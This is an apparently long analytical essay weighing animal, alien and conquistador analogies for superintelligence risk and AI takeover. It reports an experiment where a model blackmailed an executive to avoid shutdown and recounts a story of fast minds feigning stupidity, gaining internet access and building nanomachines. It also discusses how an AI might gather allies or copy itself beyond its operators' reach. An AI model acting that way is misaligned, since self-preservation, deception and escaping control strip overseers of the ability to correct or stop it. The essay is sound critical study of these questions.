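The outcome is different again if there is no second machine. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith argues that people may keep well-paid work because computing power is limited, even if AI becomes better at every job. In his example, a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, compared with $200 for a human doctor. The same computing power would produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, so it makes sense to use it for engineering and let the human see the patient. This works as long as something limits the supply of AI without limiting people. If energy is the only limit, Smith accepts that the owners of AI could bid up its price until people can't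 afford food. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he added that his argument supports restricting how much land and energy data centres can take.

Matthew Barnett, who objected to the chimpanzee comparison, is more pessimistic about wages. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), he uses a standard model in which output depends on technology *A*, labour *L*, capital *K* and land *W*:

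*Y* = *A* × *L*^α × *K*^β × *W*^γ, where α + β + γ = 1

In a competitive market, the wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour. If AI systems can do any human job, building more of them adds to *L*, and they can also build more machines and factories, which adds to *K*, but nobody can add to *W*. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of *s*, wages in the model change by a factor of *s*^(−γ). If γ is 0.2, a thousandfold expansion would cut wages to a quarter, unless better technology made up the difference.

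Barnett thinks technology may well make up the difference for years, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, but not for ever. Even 1 per cent annual productivity growth would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. People with land, savings or a government that supports them could still live well. Like the example of the chips and meals, his model assumes that an AI system pays for what it uses.

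### Earth's share of the sunlight

In 2024 Yudkowsky answered people who expect a superintelligence to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. In the terms used above, they think *C* is tiny. He agreed that it is. Imagine that a superintelligence surrounds the sun with solar collectors and has to decide whether to leave a gap for Earth. Earth's radius *r* is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the sun *d* is about 150 billion, so the fraction of sunlight that reaches it is

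(*r*/2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of his fortune is $77. Yudkowsky pointed out that Arnault won't send you $77 merely because he wouldn't miss it.

Several readers replied that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, which is more than a million times as much as $77. Anyone who predicted that such a rich man would spare something for the less fortunate would have been right. Yudkowsky had already answered this objection in an earlier version that used Bill Gates. He argued that a rich man's charity goes to causes he has chosen, and you probably aren't one of them. He insisted that the analogy was meant only to show that a low price isn't a reason to buy something you don't want, and it does show that. If *V*, *G* and *R* are all zero, a superintelligence has no reason to leave the gap,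 however small *C* is.

But the smaller *C* is, the less concern it would take to outweigh it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a superintelligence might care about us a little, and with *C* this small, a little could be enough. Readers who disagreed thought that Yudkowsky's fraction understates what a superintelligence would give up by sparing Earth, because it could also use the planet's own materials. They also doubted that a superintelligence that cared slightly about people would want to leave them as they are, since it might be satisfied by something that merely resembles a human life.

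In the same discussion, Barnett argued that *R* might not be zero. He said the United States could easily occupy Costa Rica but doesn't, because even an easy war can cost more than it brings in. His opponents expected a superintelligence to invent weapons, perhaps microscopic machines, that would let it kill everyone using almost no resources. Whether it could is a question about technology, and the comparison with Arnault's wealth doesn't help answer it.

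Yudkowsky also rejected the hope that trade would protect us, arguing that comparative advantage didn't save horses from the glue factory when cars arrived or stop Europeans from taking Native Americans' land. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, agrees with his conclusion but argues that the examples could mislead people about the theory. Ricardo, the economist who developed it, compared trading with being left alone, and assumed that either country could refuse to trade and still support itself. Horses never had that choice, so their fate isn't an exception to the theory. A conqueror who can take the land, the labour or both doesn't need to offer terms. Whether people could refuse a superintelligence's terms depends on *R*, or on whether it respects property for reasons of its own.

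### The ants are still here

The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* reported the 2015 answers under a headline saying that AI could wipe out humanity "as humans will be like ants". In Hawking's example, though, the builders flood only one anthill. Nobody has wiped out ants, and there are millions of them for every person. If a superintelligence treated us exactly as we treat ants, it would destroy some towns and ignore the rest, which would be a catastrophe but not extinction.

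The ants' survival isn't a reason to feel safe either. They survive our building projects because they are small, breed quickly and live in many places we have no use for. A superintelligence that wanted all the sunlight would leave no such places. We can't infer from how humans treat ants whether it would want that much, because people have never built on such a scale.

People who want an analogy for a worse outcome than a flooded anthill usually choose larger animals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the "gorilla problem". Gorillas are stronger than we are, but their survival now depends on what people decide to do with their forests, because our ancestors became more intelligent than theirs. The analogy gives more support to the claim that humans could lose control than to the claim that they could go extinct. Both species of gorilla are critically endangered, but mountain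 gorillas have recovered to more than 1,000 because people protect them.

As a precedent for extinction, people cite mammoths, giant ground sloths and the many other large mammals that disappeared over the past 50,000 years as humans spread around the world. Researchers still disagree about how much hunting and the changing climate each contributed. Hunting would explain how humans could cause extinctions without intending to, though people hunted these animals for food, and an AI system wouldn't have that motive. It might still resemble those hunters by continuing to take what it wanted until nothing was left.

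Horses are an intermediate case between gorillas and ants. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the number of horses fell by more than 80 per cent from its peak around 1910. Some of the remaining horses did work that machines couldn't yet do as well, and others had owners who loved them. The supplement predicts that we will lose any usefulness to AI systems, so our survival would depend on whether they care about us.

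A reader of the magazine The Argument thought that horses were a selective example. People control how many horses there are, but they have never managed to control malaria mosquitoes, which are far less intelligent. The same objection applies to mammoths, because anyone arguing about whether we will die out can pick an extinct animal or a surviving one, such as rats, to fit the conclusion they started with.

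### Which gap does the harm?

Laying the animals side by side makes it harder to pick a favourite:

| | Intelligence compared with ours | Size | Can people bargain with them? | Do people care about them? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ants | far lower | tiny | no | hardly | abundant |
| Malaria mosquitoes | far lower | tiny | no | people want fewer | abundant |
| Horses | lower | large | no, but people can train them | many people do | fewer, but secure |
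| Gorillas | closest to ours | large | barely | many people do now | critically endangered |
| Mammoths | lower | very large | no | probably only as food | extinct |

Ants have fared better than gorillas, even though the gap in intelligence between humans and ants is wider. Five animals are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that the gap doesn't decide the outcome by itself. Size seems to matter more here. A gorilla needs a lot of forest and usually has one infant every few years, so a population that loses its land or its adults takes a long time to recover. People are also large, breed slowly and need a lot of land and energy, so gorillas are a better analogy than ants for an argument about competition over resources.

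The difference in size can also make the ant comparison misleading, since we tread on ants partly because we don't see them. The Independent's summary, that computers might "kill us by accident", suggests this kind of harm, but a superintelligence would hardly overlook eight billion people. Hawking's own example avoids the problem because his builder knows the anthill is there.

Concern doesn't follow from intelligence either. The people who hunted mammoths were probably about as clever as the people who now guard gorillas, but they wanted completely different things from the animals. AI developers have some influence over what their systems care about and are trying to use it, whereas ants had no influence over what humans would come to care about. Conitzer notes that ants didn't create us, and sets this aside because he only wants to know what it would look like for a much more intelligent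 species to serve a simpler one. But it can't be set aside in an argument about indifference, because it bears directly on *V*.

Conitzer's memoirs also suggest how an attempt to instil concern could go wrong. In one, humans feel deep satisfaction whenever they save ants from an anteater, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies in order to kill the anteaters at the last moment. The ants would be better off without these humans, even though the humans are not indifferent to them.

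Smith (2025) wrote in *My thoughts on AI safety* that asking what a godlike AI would do is like ants five million years ago asking what humans might do to their anthills in 2025. If that is right, it supports caution, but it also counts against Hawking's version, because ants who couldn't have foreseen dams couldn't have foreseen our indifference either. The animal cases in the table don't solve this problem, because the stronger side is human in every row. They show how one species, with its own appetites and affections, has treated several others, and they include no other kind of stronger agent to compare with us.

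## Aliens: is AI like the arrival of a foreign intelligence?

People who want to compare superintelligence to a stronger party that isn't human usually turn to aliens once they run out of familiar animals. They do so in at least three arguments, any of which can fail without affecting the others. Stuart Russell imagines a civilisation on its way to Earth, and concludes that people should prepare for superintelligence. Yudkowsky imagines a message from the stars, and concludes that a fast enough thinker could learn and do far more than its makers expect. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, calls AI systems themselves alien beings, which suggests that their motives may be unlike ours.

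Nobody has met an alien, so we have no record of what happens when one arrives. Hawking warned in 2010 that a more advanced civilisation would probably destroy us, but he was reasoning from human history, as Livio recalls in *Intelligent Machines* (2015). Anyone who reasons from Hawking's aliens to AI is still relying on human history, and would do better to examine actual cases of contact between human societies. Russell's and Yudkowsky's aliens are thought experiments. They can make a principle clear, and we can test that principle by checking whether it still holds without the aliens.

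### Out of the office

Russell first compared the arrival of superintelligent AI to that of aliens in November 2013, before an audience of mostly retired people at an art gallery in south London. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he recalls offering them five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future: we all die, we live for ever, we conquer the universe with faster-than-light travel, a superior alien civilisation visits us, or we invent superintelligent AI. He chose the last, partly because it might bring about some of the others. He then asked what would happen if the aliens gave notice that they would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He expected pandemonium, but described the response to AI as "underwhelming".

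He later turned this into a joke in which the aliens send an email and humanity sends back an out-of-office reply. A 2014 article in The Independent by Russell, Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek included a version in which humanity tells the aliens to call when they get here and promises to leave the lights on.

In Russell's analogy, the projected feature is a judgement about what people ought to do. He argues that it would be reckless to ignore the aliens, so it is reckless to ignore superintelligence. The argument doesn't depend on the aliens being hostile, since ignoring such powerful visitors would be reckless even if we had no idea what they wanted.

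We can state the principle without them. Preparing is worth the cost if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the arrival ends in disaster if nobody prepares, *r* is the fraction of that risk that preparation would remove, *L* is the loss in a disaster, and *c* is the cost of preparing. Suppose *p* is 10 per cent and preparation removes only a hundredth of the risk. With eight billion lives at stake, preparing would still save eight million on average. The same calculation applies to an asteroid, so the principle still holds.

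In the email analogy, the aliens have announced that they are coming, but people disagree about whether and when superintelligence will arrive, and about how dangerous it would be. The analogy can't settle the value of *p*. Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction in the coming decades at 10 to 20 per cent, but he calls such numbers "gut feelings" in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), a transcript of an interview with him. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, objects that no scientific research supports the figure, according to Fakti's *Geoffrey Hinton*.

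Two other differences affect *r*. People could do little about a fleet that had already set off, but Russell points out that AI is "something over which we have some say". We can change the design or decide not to build it. This strengthens his argument, because preparation could achieve more. But AI developers also, in effect, give us weaker systems to study first, which aliens wouldn't do. Some preparation may therefore be easier and more effective if we wait until we know more. Waiting is dangerous if the last step comes quickly, or if the weaker systems don't show the fault that matters.

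In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, comes close to applying the test of removing the aliens. He imagines a "country of geniuses" appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, with 50 million inhabitants who are all more capable than any Nobel prizewinner and think about ten times as fast as everyone else. He asks what a national security adviser should make of it. The adviser would obviously be alarmed, even though the scenario has no aliens. Amodei admits that the comparison is imperfect, because the geniuses might be completely obedient or have very strange motives. A reader who pictures a country of people may forget the second possibility.

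Hinton has used a harsher version, in which astronomers spot an alien invasion fleet through a telescope. He assumes too much by making the aliens hostile, whereas Russell's email leaves their intentions open.

The joke about the empty office is also out of date. In 2014, Russell and his co-authors complained that there was little serious research on the dangers outside a few non-profit institutes. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Hinton had joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. Humanity has at least noticed the warning, but Russell's principle also concerns whether it is doing enough.

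### Half a billion years in three days

In Yudkowsky's 2008 short story "That Alien Message", humans represent the AI and aliens represent humans. The people in the story are much cleverer than we are. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, timed so that the pattern is visible only from Earth. In a month and a half they transmit 32 × 512 × 256 bits, or about 4.2 million, and then stop for ten years.

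Scientists use the ten years before the second batch to work out that the message is probably a picture of objects in a space with more dimensions than ours. The second batch is the next frame of a film. By the third, they have a good idea of how things move there. Thousands of years later, they realise that creatures with tentacles are trying to teach them to say "rock", and conclude that the senders are not very intelligent.

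From then on, the humans pretend to be stupid. They talk the aliens into giving them internet access, break into other computers, and study the aliens' equivalent of biology. Finally they pay an unsuspecting alien to mix the contents of some vials, which produces the first of several generations of microscopic machines. All this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, so the humans live about 60 billion times as fast. The ten years between frames are about five milliseconds to the aliens.

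The feature projected from aliens to AI is the ability to work out an unfamiliar world from very little data and take control of it before anyone there notices. This combines a claim about inference with claims about speed and action, and some of these claims are better supported than others without the alien analogy.

The argument about inference holds up best. A yes-or-no observation can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. To pick out one of a billion equally likely hypotheses, an ideal reasoner needs about 30 such observations, since 2³⁰ is just over a billion. A reasoner who eliminates only a quarter each time needs 73. Yudkowsky argues that human scientists are much further from the ideal than this, so a better reasoner could learn far more from the same data. This argument is about evidence and doesn't depend on whether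 aliens exist.

His most famous example goes further. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity, as one hypothesis among several, by the third frame of a falling apple. Three frames are the fewest that reveal an acceleration. If the apple has fallen distances *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ in frames a time *t* apart, its acceleration is

*a* = (*x*₃ − 2*x*₂ + *x*₁)/*t*²

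At 30 frames per second, the apple falls about 1.1 centimetres further in the second interval than in the first. Checking that the acceleration is constant takes a fourth frame. Relativity changes the 1.1 centimetres by less than one part in a billion, much less than the width of an atom, so no webcam could confirm the theory. Yudkowsky claims only that the system would consider it, and he may be right. But to act, a system must also find out which of its hypotheses is true.

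One reader raised the related problem that a film of a falling rock is compatible with almost any psychology in its makers, so no amount of intelligence could extract from it a plan for manipulating them. The humans in the story learn about the aliens' minds later, by talking to them. Unlike Yudkowsky's humans, today's AI systems don't face this obstacle, because developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing.

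Speed needs more care. Someone who can think for years between two of an overseer's remarks will have planned for most replies, and the overseer can't follow the planning as it happens. This too is true without aliens. But a real conflict has slow steps, and we can calculate how much they hold back a fast thinker. If a fraction *s* of a project consists of waiting for outside events, and thinking becomes *k* times as fast, the whole project becomes

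1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

times as fast. When a tenth of the time goes on waiting, the project can never be more than ten times as fast, even with instant thought. Yudkowsky's humans reduce the waiting by simulating the aliens' physics, which they can do because they have already worked it out.

In the rest of the plot, the aliens provide internet access, their laboratories make molecules to order, and one of them mixes the vials. Humanity keeps its secret and its common purpose for half a billion years. A superintelligence might have similar luck, but the story gives us no reason to expect it, because Yudkowsky could write whatever he liked. Rational Animations describes its animated version, *That Alien Message* (2024), only as an illustration of advantages a superintelligence could have, and the story can support that claim.

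### Minds with another history

Hinton asked whether "we are creating alien beings" in talks and interviews throughout 2025 and 2026, including in Kennedy's *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (November 2026). Russell uses aliens to represent an event and Yudkowsky's story is about abilities, but Hinton is describing what AI systems are. If they are alien, we can't assume that their goals match ours.

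Some of Hinton's reasons are about how AI systems learn. Developers can run many copies of one neural network, let each learn from different data, and then share what it learns with all the others, whereas people can pass on what they know only by slow methods such as talking. Like Omohundro, Hinton also expects AI systems to seek power and try to survive, whatever their goals.

Hesse's categories show how far the comparison goes:

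| | AI systems and imagined aliens |
|---|---|
| Positive analogy | No evolutionary history or childhood in common with us; internal workings that we find hard to understand; possibly very fast thought and very large numbers |
| Negative analogy | AI systems learn from human text; people build them and choose which to keep; people meet weaker versions first |
| Neutral analogy | Whether they have concepts like ours, reason as we do, behave like us in new situations, or want similar things |

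The alien side of this table is invented, so adding more similarities would prove nothing. The argument depends on the causal principle that a mind's motives come from the history that produced it. If so, a mind with a completely different history would probably have different motives. This is plausible, but AI systems' history isn't completely different from ours, because they learn from a vast record of it. That could be a critical difference between AI and aliens.

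Hinton's own examples show the problem with comparing AI to aliens. In the 2025 interview, he was most worried by a language model that tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being switched off. He said it had learned to do this from text on the internet. Blackmail is a very human crime, and the model apparently learned it from us. His remedy also assumes that we can influence how AI behaves. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hinton compared choosing training data with raising a child, whom nobody would teach to read from the diaries of serial killers.

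Barnett, by contrast, expects AI systems to be "born directly into our society" and to fill roles people have made for them. In his view, they will speak our languages, share most of our concepts, and be friends with hundreds of millions of people. He also expects developers to inspect them and select the ones that behave well, progress to be gradual, and regulation to increase as AI's effects grow.

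Most of Barnett's picture describes how people will make and use AI systems. A critic noted that the same facts, such as AIs being everywhere and talking to us constantly, would sound alarming if we began by imagining an incomprehensible intelligence. The critic added that providing friendship isn't the same as being a friend. Barnett's picture does count against the idea that AI will arrive from nowhere, as aliens would, but it doesn't show what the systems will want. He also limited it to the period when AI matches human intelligence and begins to exceed it slightly, so it offers little evidence about a superintelligence.

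Barnett found it odd that people would compare AI with beings nobody has seen when they could use language models or domesticated animals instead. One reply was that familiar things aren't necessarily similar to AI. Another was that "alien" means we have no idea what AI will do, so it is less likely to make people overconfident than a comparison with today's models. Barnett answered that the word makes people think of something much more definite, such as the invaders in Hollywood films. The two sides were partly talking about different uses of the word. Using "alien" to admit ignorance is harmless, but it doesn't support the claim that AI will be hostile.

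### The actress and her part

Yudkowsky has compared a chatbot's personality to a character played by an unseen actress. We can learn little about the actress from a kind character, and she may stop playing the part. If he is right, Barnett's friendly AI systems could have motives very different from the ones they display.

Ordinary good behaviour is weak evidence because both sides predict it. A system with human-like motives would be polite, and so would one that had only learned how polite people write. To tell them apart, researchers have to look inside the systems or put them in situations where the two kinds would act differently, and several researchers have tried.

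The clearest answer concerns concepts. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2025) showed AI models three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. From 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects, they identified 66 dimensions that the models seemed to use. Many were easy to interpret, such as whether something is an animal or food, and they resembled the dimensions behind human answers. So current models sort everyday objects much as people do. However, they may have learned this from human writing, which is full of information about how people group things, and two minds can sort objects alike while wanting different things done with them.

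The evidence on reasoning is more mixed. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traced how parts of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced one another, and checked the results by strengthening or suppressing those parts. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used partly the same internal features each time. When it was asked to add 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, even though it hadn't used that method. The researchers said their technique gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the rest of the model may be stranger or more familiar than these examples.

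An unfamiliar problem can also have a familiar solution. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how the same model determines where to end a line in fixed-width text. The model gets no image of the page, so it has to track the number of characters. It uses features that each respond to a certain range of positions, rather like the cells in an animal's brain that fire when the animal is in a particular place. A mind can therefore arrive at the same method without sharing our history, but this isn't evidence that it shares our motives.

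In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices that people made in 160 psychology experiments. They report that it predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who was unconvinced, found that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually recall about seven. Centaur had learned to match human choices in the experiments without acquiring the limits that help produce them, so we can't count on it to resemble people elsewhere.

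Experiments on how models behave under pressure give more direct evidence about their motives. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) had 16 models handle email at a fictional company. In one test, the model discovered that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 per cent of trials. The researchers had deliberately left the model few alternatives and placed the affair where it would notice, so it may have been continuing the story as a thriller writer would. In another version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the cases where it said it believed the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those where it said it was a test. These results refute the idea that learning from people makes a system safe, but they don't show that its motives are alien, since plenty of people have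 committed blackmail to keep their jobs.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked more directly for Yudkowsky's actress by recording the internal activity of three openly available models as they played 275 characters. The main difference between the characters was how closely each resembled the helpful assistant the models normally play. When the researchers pushed the activity away from the assistant, the models more readily took on other identities, and emotional conversations could cause a similar drift. This supports the view that the assistant is one character among many. But the others were also recognisable characters from human writing, and the study didn't find a performer with goals of her own behind them, though it wasn't designed to rule one out.

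Hinton and his critics also disagree about whether AI systems can have experiences or genuine desires. The notice of his talk *Living with Alien Beings* rejects the idea that they can't. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in 2026 that researchers are creating "interactive fiction", which imitates the language of real beings. Lichtenberg thinks that much of the urgency disappears if Marcus is right. But the danger Hinton describes could remain, because a system could pursue power as a step towards a goal without feeling anything, much as a chess engine pursues a win.

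Researchers have partial answers about the concepts, reasoning and behaviour of current models, but the question of the models' motives is still open. Even the partial answers may not hold for future models. Hinton expects language models to follow AlphaGo, which first learned Go by imitating experts and then improved by playing against itself. A language model could similarly look for contradictions among its beliefs and learn from resolving them, without needing much more human text. If he is right, human writing will shape the most capable systems less and less, and the largest difference between AI and aliens will shrink.

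## Spanish and Portuguese conquests: can a small force take over a large society?

The conquests of the early sixteenth century really happened, so they can supply evidence that a thought experiment about aliens can't. In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men. Two years later he controlled the capital of an empire of several million people.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, compared such conquests with an AI takeover in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), an essay for the research group AI Impacts. The conquerors started with a tiny fraction of the power in the regions they went on to control, so he offered them as counterexamples to the view that an AI system couldn't take over the world unless it had more power than everyone else combined. One version of the argument he was answering is that China is far more capable than any single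 person and still can't take over the world, so an AI system would have to be vastly more capable than the most powerful human.

### Three campaigns

Cortés marched inland to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, an island city of more than 200,000 people. The emperor received Cortés, who took him hostage and tried to rule through him. The expedition was illegal, so the governor of Cuba sent a force twice its size to arrest Cortés, who defeated it and recruited the survivors. Meanwhile the city turned against the men he had left there. In the summer of 1520 the Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses and took refuge with the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs. Cortés returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, and defeated a defending force of 80,000 to 300,000 warriors and 400 boats.

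Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just beaten his brother in a civil war, and he agreed to a meeting. Pizarro captured him in an ambush, gave orders through him for months and then killed him. With the help of some Inca generals, Pizarro took the capital, Cuzco, and ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. Manco later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't recapture the city. Spain didn't fully control the region until 1572.

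The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque wanted to control trade in the Indian Ocean by seizing its most important ports. He usually had about 1,000 European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, but his attack on Aden failed in 1513, which left the trade route through the Red Sea open. Kokotajlo's claim that Afonso had completed his plan by 1513 is therefore too generous.

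Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world, even if it has few resources, knows little about its opponents and is fighting among itself. Its technology and cunning have to be better than theirs, but not by much. He inferred that a takeover by a small AI in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people sometimes think, but added that a few cases from history don't prove anything about AI.

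Kokotajlo doubted that technology alone could explain the conquests. He didn't believe that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He guessed that the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had practised. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent generations seizing ports and building forts around Africa.

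### The warrior on the beach

Yudkowsky and Soares use the same conquest differently in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine an Aztec warrior who sees a Spanish ship approaching, bigger than any canoe he knows. His friends are confident they can beat as many warriors as the ship could hold. He wonders whether the strangers' weapons are as far ahead of bows as their ship is ahead of canoes, and imagines a stick that kills anyone they point it at. A sceptic tells him to explain exactly how the strangers could win, and dismisses the stick as fantasy.

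This answers the same demand as Yudkowsky's argument about Kasparov, but it also shows that the warrior could lose to something he didn't know was possible. Chess can't show this, because a beaten player can see afterwards that every move was legal.

The book then goes further. It predicts that a superintelligence would attack with technology we hadn't thought possible, and says this "has usually happened" when groups with different levels of technology meet. The warrior's story is a single encounter, chosen because the ship really was dangerous, so it can't support "usually".

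The Spanish conquest is a poor example of victory through an unimaginable weapon. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from 2020, Kokotajlo said that the Spaniards mostly fought with swords and that their guns took two minutes to reload. After reading more history, he ranked horses as their most useful technology, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and then guns. He thought the boats they built for the lake around Tenochtitlán might belong higher up. The greatest danger to the defenders was that their neighbours would join the Spaniards, and they would not have foreseen this by correctly guessing that guns existed.

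Yudkowsky and Soares also compare a conflict with superintelligence to an army from 1825 fighting one from 2025. The technological gap is much larger than in the Spanish conquests, so the comparison fits their claim better. But the modern army brings its weapons with it, as the Spaniards did, while a superintelligence would start with whatever technology people already had and would need to get anything new built.

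They answer this with the example of a blacksmith a thousand years ago, who could have built a simple refrigerator from a good plan without knowing that a gas cools when it expands, and would have been amazed by the cold air. People might likewise build a superintelligence's devices without understanding how they work. This argument depends on what physics allows and how quickly a superintelligence could find it out, and we can't learn either from the Aztecs' defeat.

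### Which causes would an AI system share?

Kokotajlo called his explanation a non-expert guess. Historians give more weight to causes outside the conquerors' control. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), emphasises disease and the divisions among indigenous peoples, and treats the exceptional ability of a few Spaniards as a myth. We can list the proposed causes and check which campaigns had them:

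| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso | An AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic among the defenders | yes, from 1520 | yes, before he arrived | no | not by default |
| Division among the defenders | resentful subjects and hostile neighbours | civil war | local rivalries | yes, between countries and companies |
| Large numbers of local allies | yes | yes | yes | possible |
| Better weapons or ships | yes | yes | yes, mainly ships | not at first |
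| Experience of earlier conquests | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Reinforcements | some | some | more | copies of itself, if it has the computers |
| Greater native intelligence | no | no | no | yes |

Matthew Barnett, the critic of the chimpanzee analogy, thought Kokotajlo had left out the main cause, which was disease. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac in about 1526, and then his heir, which set off the civil war. It also ruined the Aztec chain of command. Europeans couldn't conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, and Barnett thought this was because Africans had immunity to these diseases.

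Kokotajlo replied that no epidemic helped Afonso. He pointed out to other readers that smallpox reached Tenochtitlán only after Cortés had fled, and that it killed Cortés's allies as well. He also argued that if a force can defeat a society 10,000 times its size only after disease has cut that society's strength by 90 per cent, it has still defeated the equivalent of a society 1,000 times its size, which is nearly as surprising.

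Barnett answered that a society that loses 90 per cent of its people keeps less than 10 per cent of its strength, because nobody knows who is in command, survivors may be blind or busy nursing relatives, and the crops go untended. This is a good objection to the calculation, but 90 per cent is too high for the years of the conquests. It includes deaths from later epidemics, and Barnett later gave a figure of 40 per cent for the Aztecs.

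To test his view, Kokotajlo wrote down predictions before he read a 1,400-page nineteenth-century history of both conquests, and published the results in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. He was 80 per cent confident that, after reading it, he would give Cortés more than a 10 per cent chance of winning without smallpox. When he had read it, he put the chance at definitely above 10 per cent and possibly above 50. Writing the predictions down first was good practice, but they were vague and he marked them himself. A critic also told him that the book was badly out of date and recommended Restall and other recent historians.

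An AI system can't catch smallpox, but there is no reason to expect an epidemic to break out when such a system appears. Barnett suggested studying the danger of AI-made pandemics separately, since it doesn't depend on what happened in Mexico. Other kinds of disorder could have the same effect as disease. In response to Barnett, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then removed the limit after reading three history books. He should have kept it for Cortés and Pizarro. Of the three campaigns he discusses, only Afonso's took place without an epidemic, and Afonso captured ports rather than an empire.

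**Allies.** Spaniards made up only about 1 per cent of the army that took Tenochtitlán. The city's population outnumbered Cortés's first 500 men by more than 400 to 1, but the two armies in the final assault may have been about equal in size.

Kokotajlo doesn't see this as an objection. He describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you", in which each victory brings allies for the next fight. When a force grows this way, its initial size matters less. An army that grows from 500 to 200,000 has doubled fewer than nine times, and an army that started with 50 would need only three or four more doublings. So the conquerors' success refutes the claim that a force must begin with more power than everyone else, but not the claim that it must have more by the end.

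The local allies also had their own plans. The peoples of central Mexico had sought help against each other long before the Spaniards came, and the Tlaxcalans could reasonably have thought they were using Cortés to defeat Tenochtitlán. They kept a favoured status afterwards, but under Spanish rule. Kokotajlo found it astonishing that no local ruler had exploited the Spaniards' quarrels in the same way. He thought cunning was only a small part of the explanation, and he didn't have a complete explanation.

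AI systems could probably find human allies. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Truth Terminal, a language model that posted requests on X for money to rent its own server. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. After other people donated a different cryptocurrency, its holdings were worth about $51 million on paper, though selling them would have destroyed most of that value. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge. If AI systems couldn't find allies, the comparison with Cortés would be very weak, since 1,000 men could never have besieged Tenochtitlán alone. Robots might one day replace human helpers, but the conquests are no evidence of that.

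Pizarro benefited from division among the Inca, arriving just after a civil war. An AI system might not have the same luck, but Kokotajlo is right that wars and revolts are common, and a system could wait for one. Countries and companies that compete over AI already have reasons to distrust each other.

Division can also protect defenders. The critic who recommended Restall noted that the Spaniards did much worse against the Maya than against the Aztecs because the Maya were more fragmented. Pizarro could give orders to the Inca empire by capturing its ruler, but the Maya had no single ruler to capture. With nearly 200 governments, the world is more like the Maya in this respect, though it would become more like the Inca empire if most of those governments came to depend on the same few AI systems.

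Kokotajlo says the conquerors succeeded more or less without support from home. That is true if he means Spain and Portugal never sent their full strength. But more Spaniards kept joining Cortés, so he had twice as many at the end as at the beginning, even though many had died. The Aztecs and Inca also had no way to attack Cuba or Spain, so one defeat couldn't end the threat.

An AI system might copy itself to other computers much faster than a ship could cross the Atlantic. But until it escapes the control of the people who run those computers, they can switch it off, whereas the societies that Spain and Portugal attacked could not reach the expeditions' home ports.

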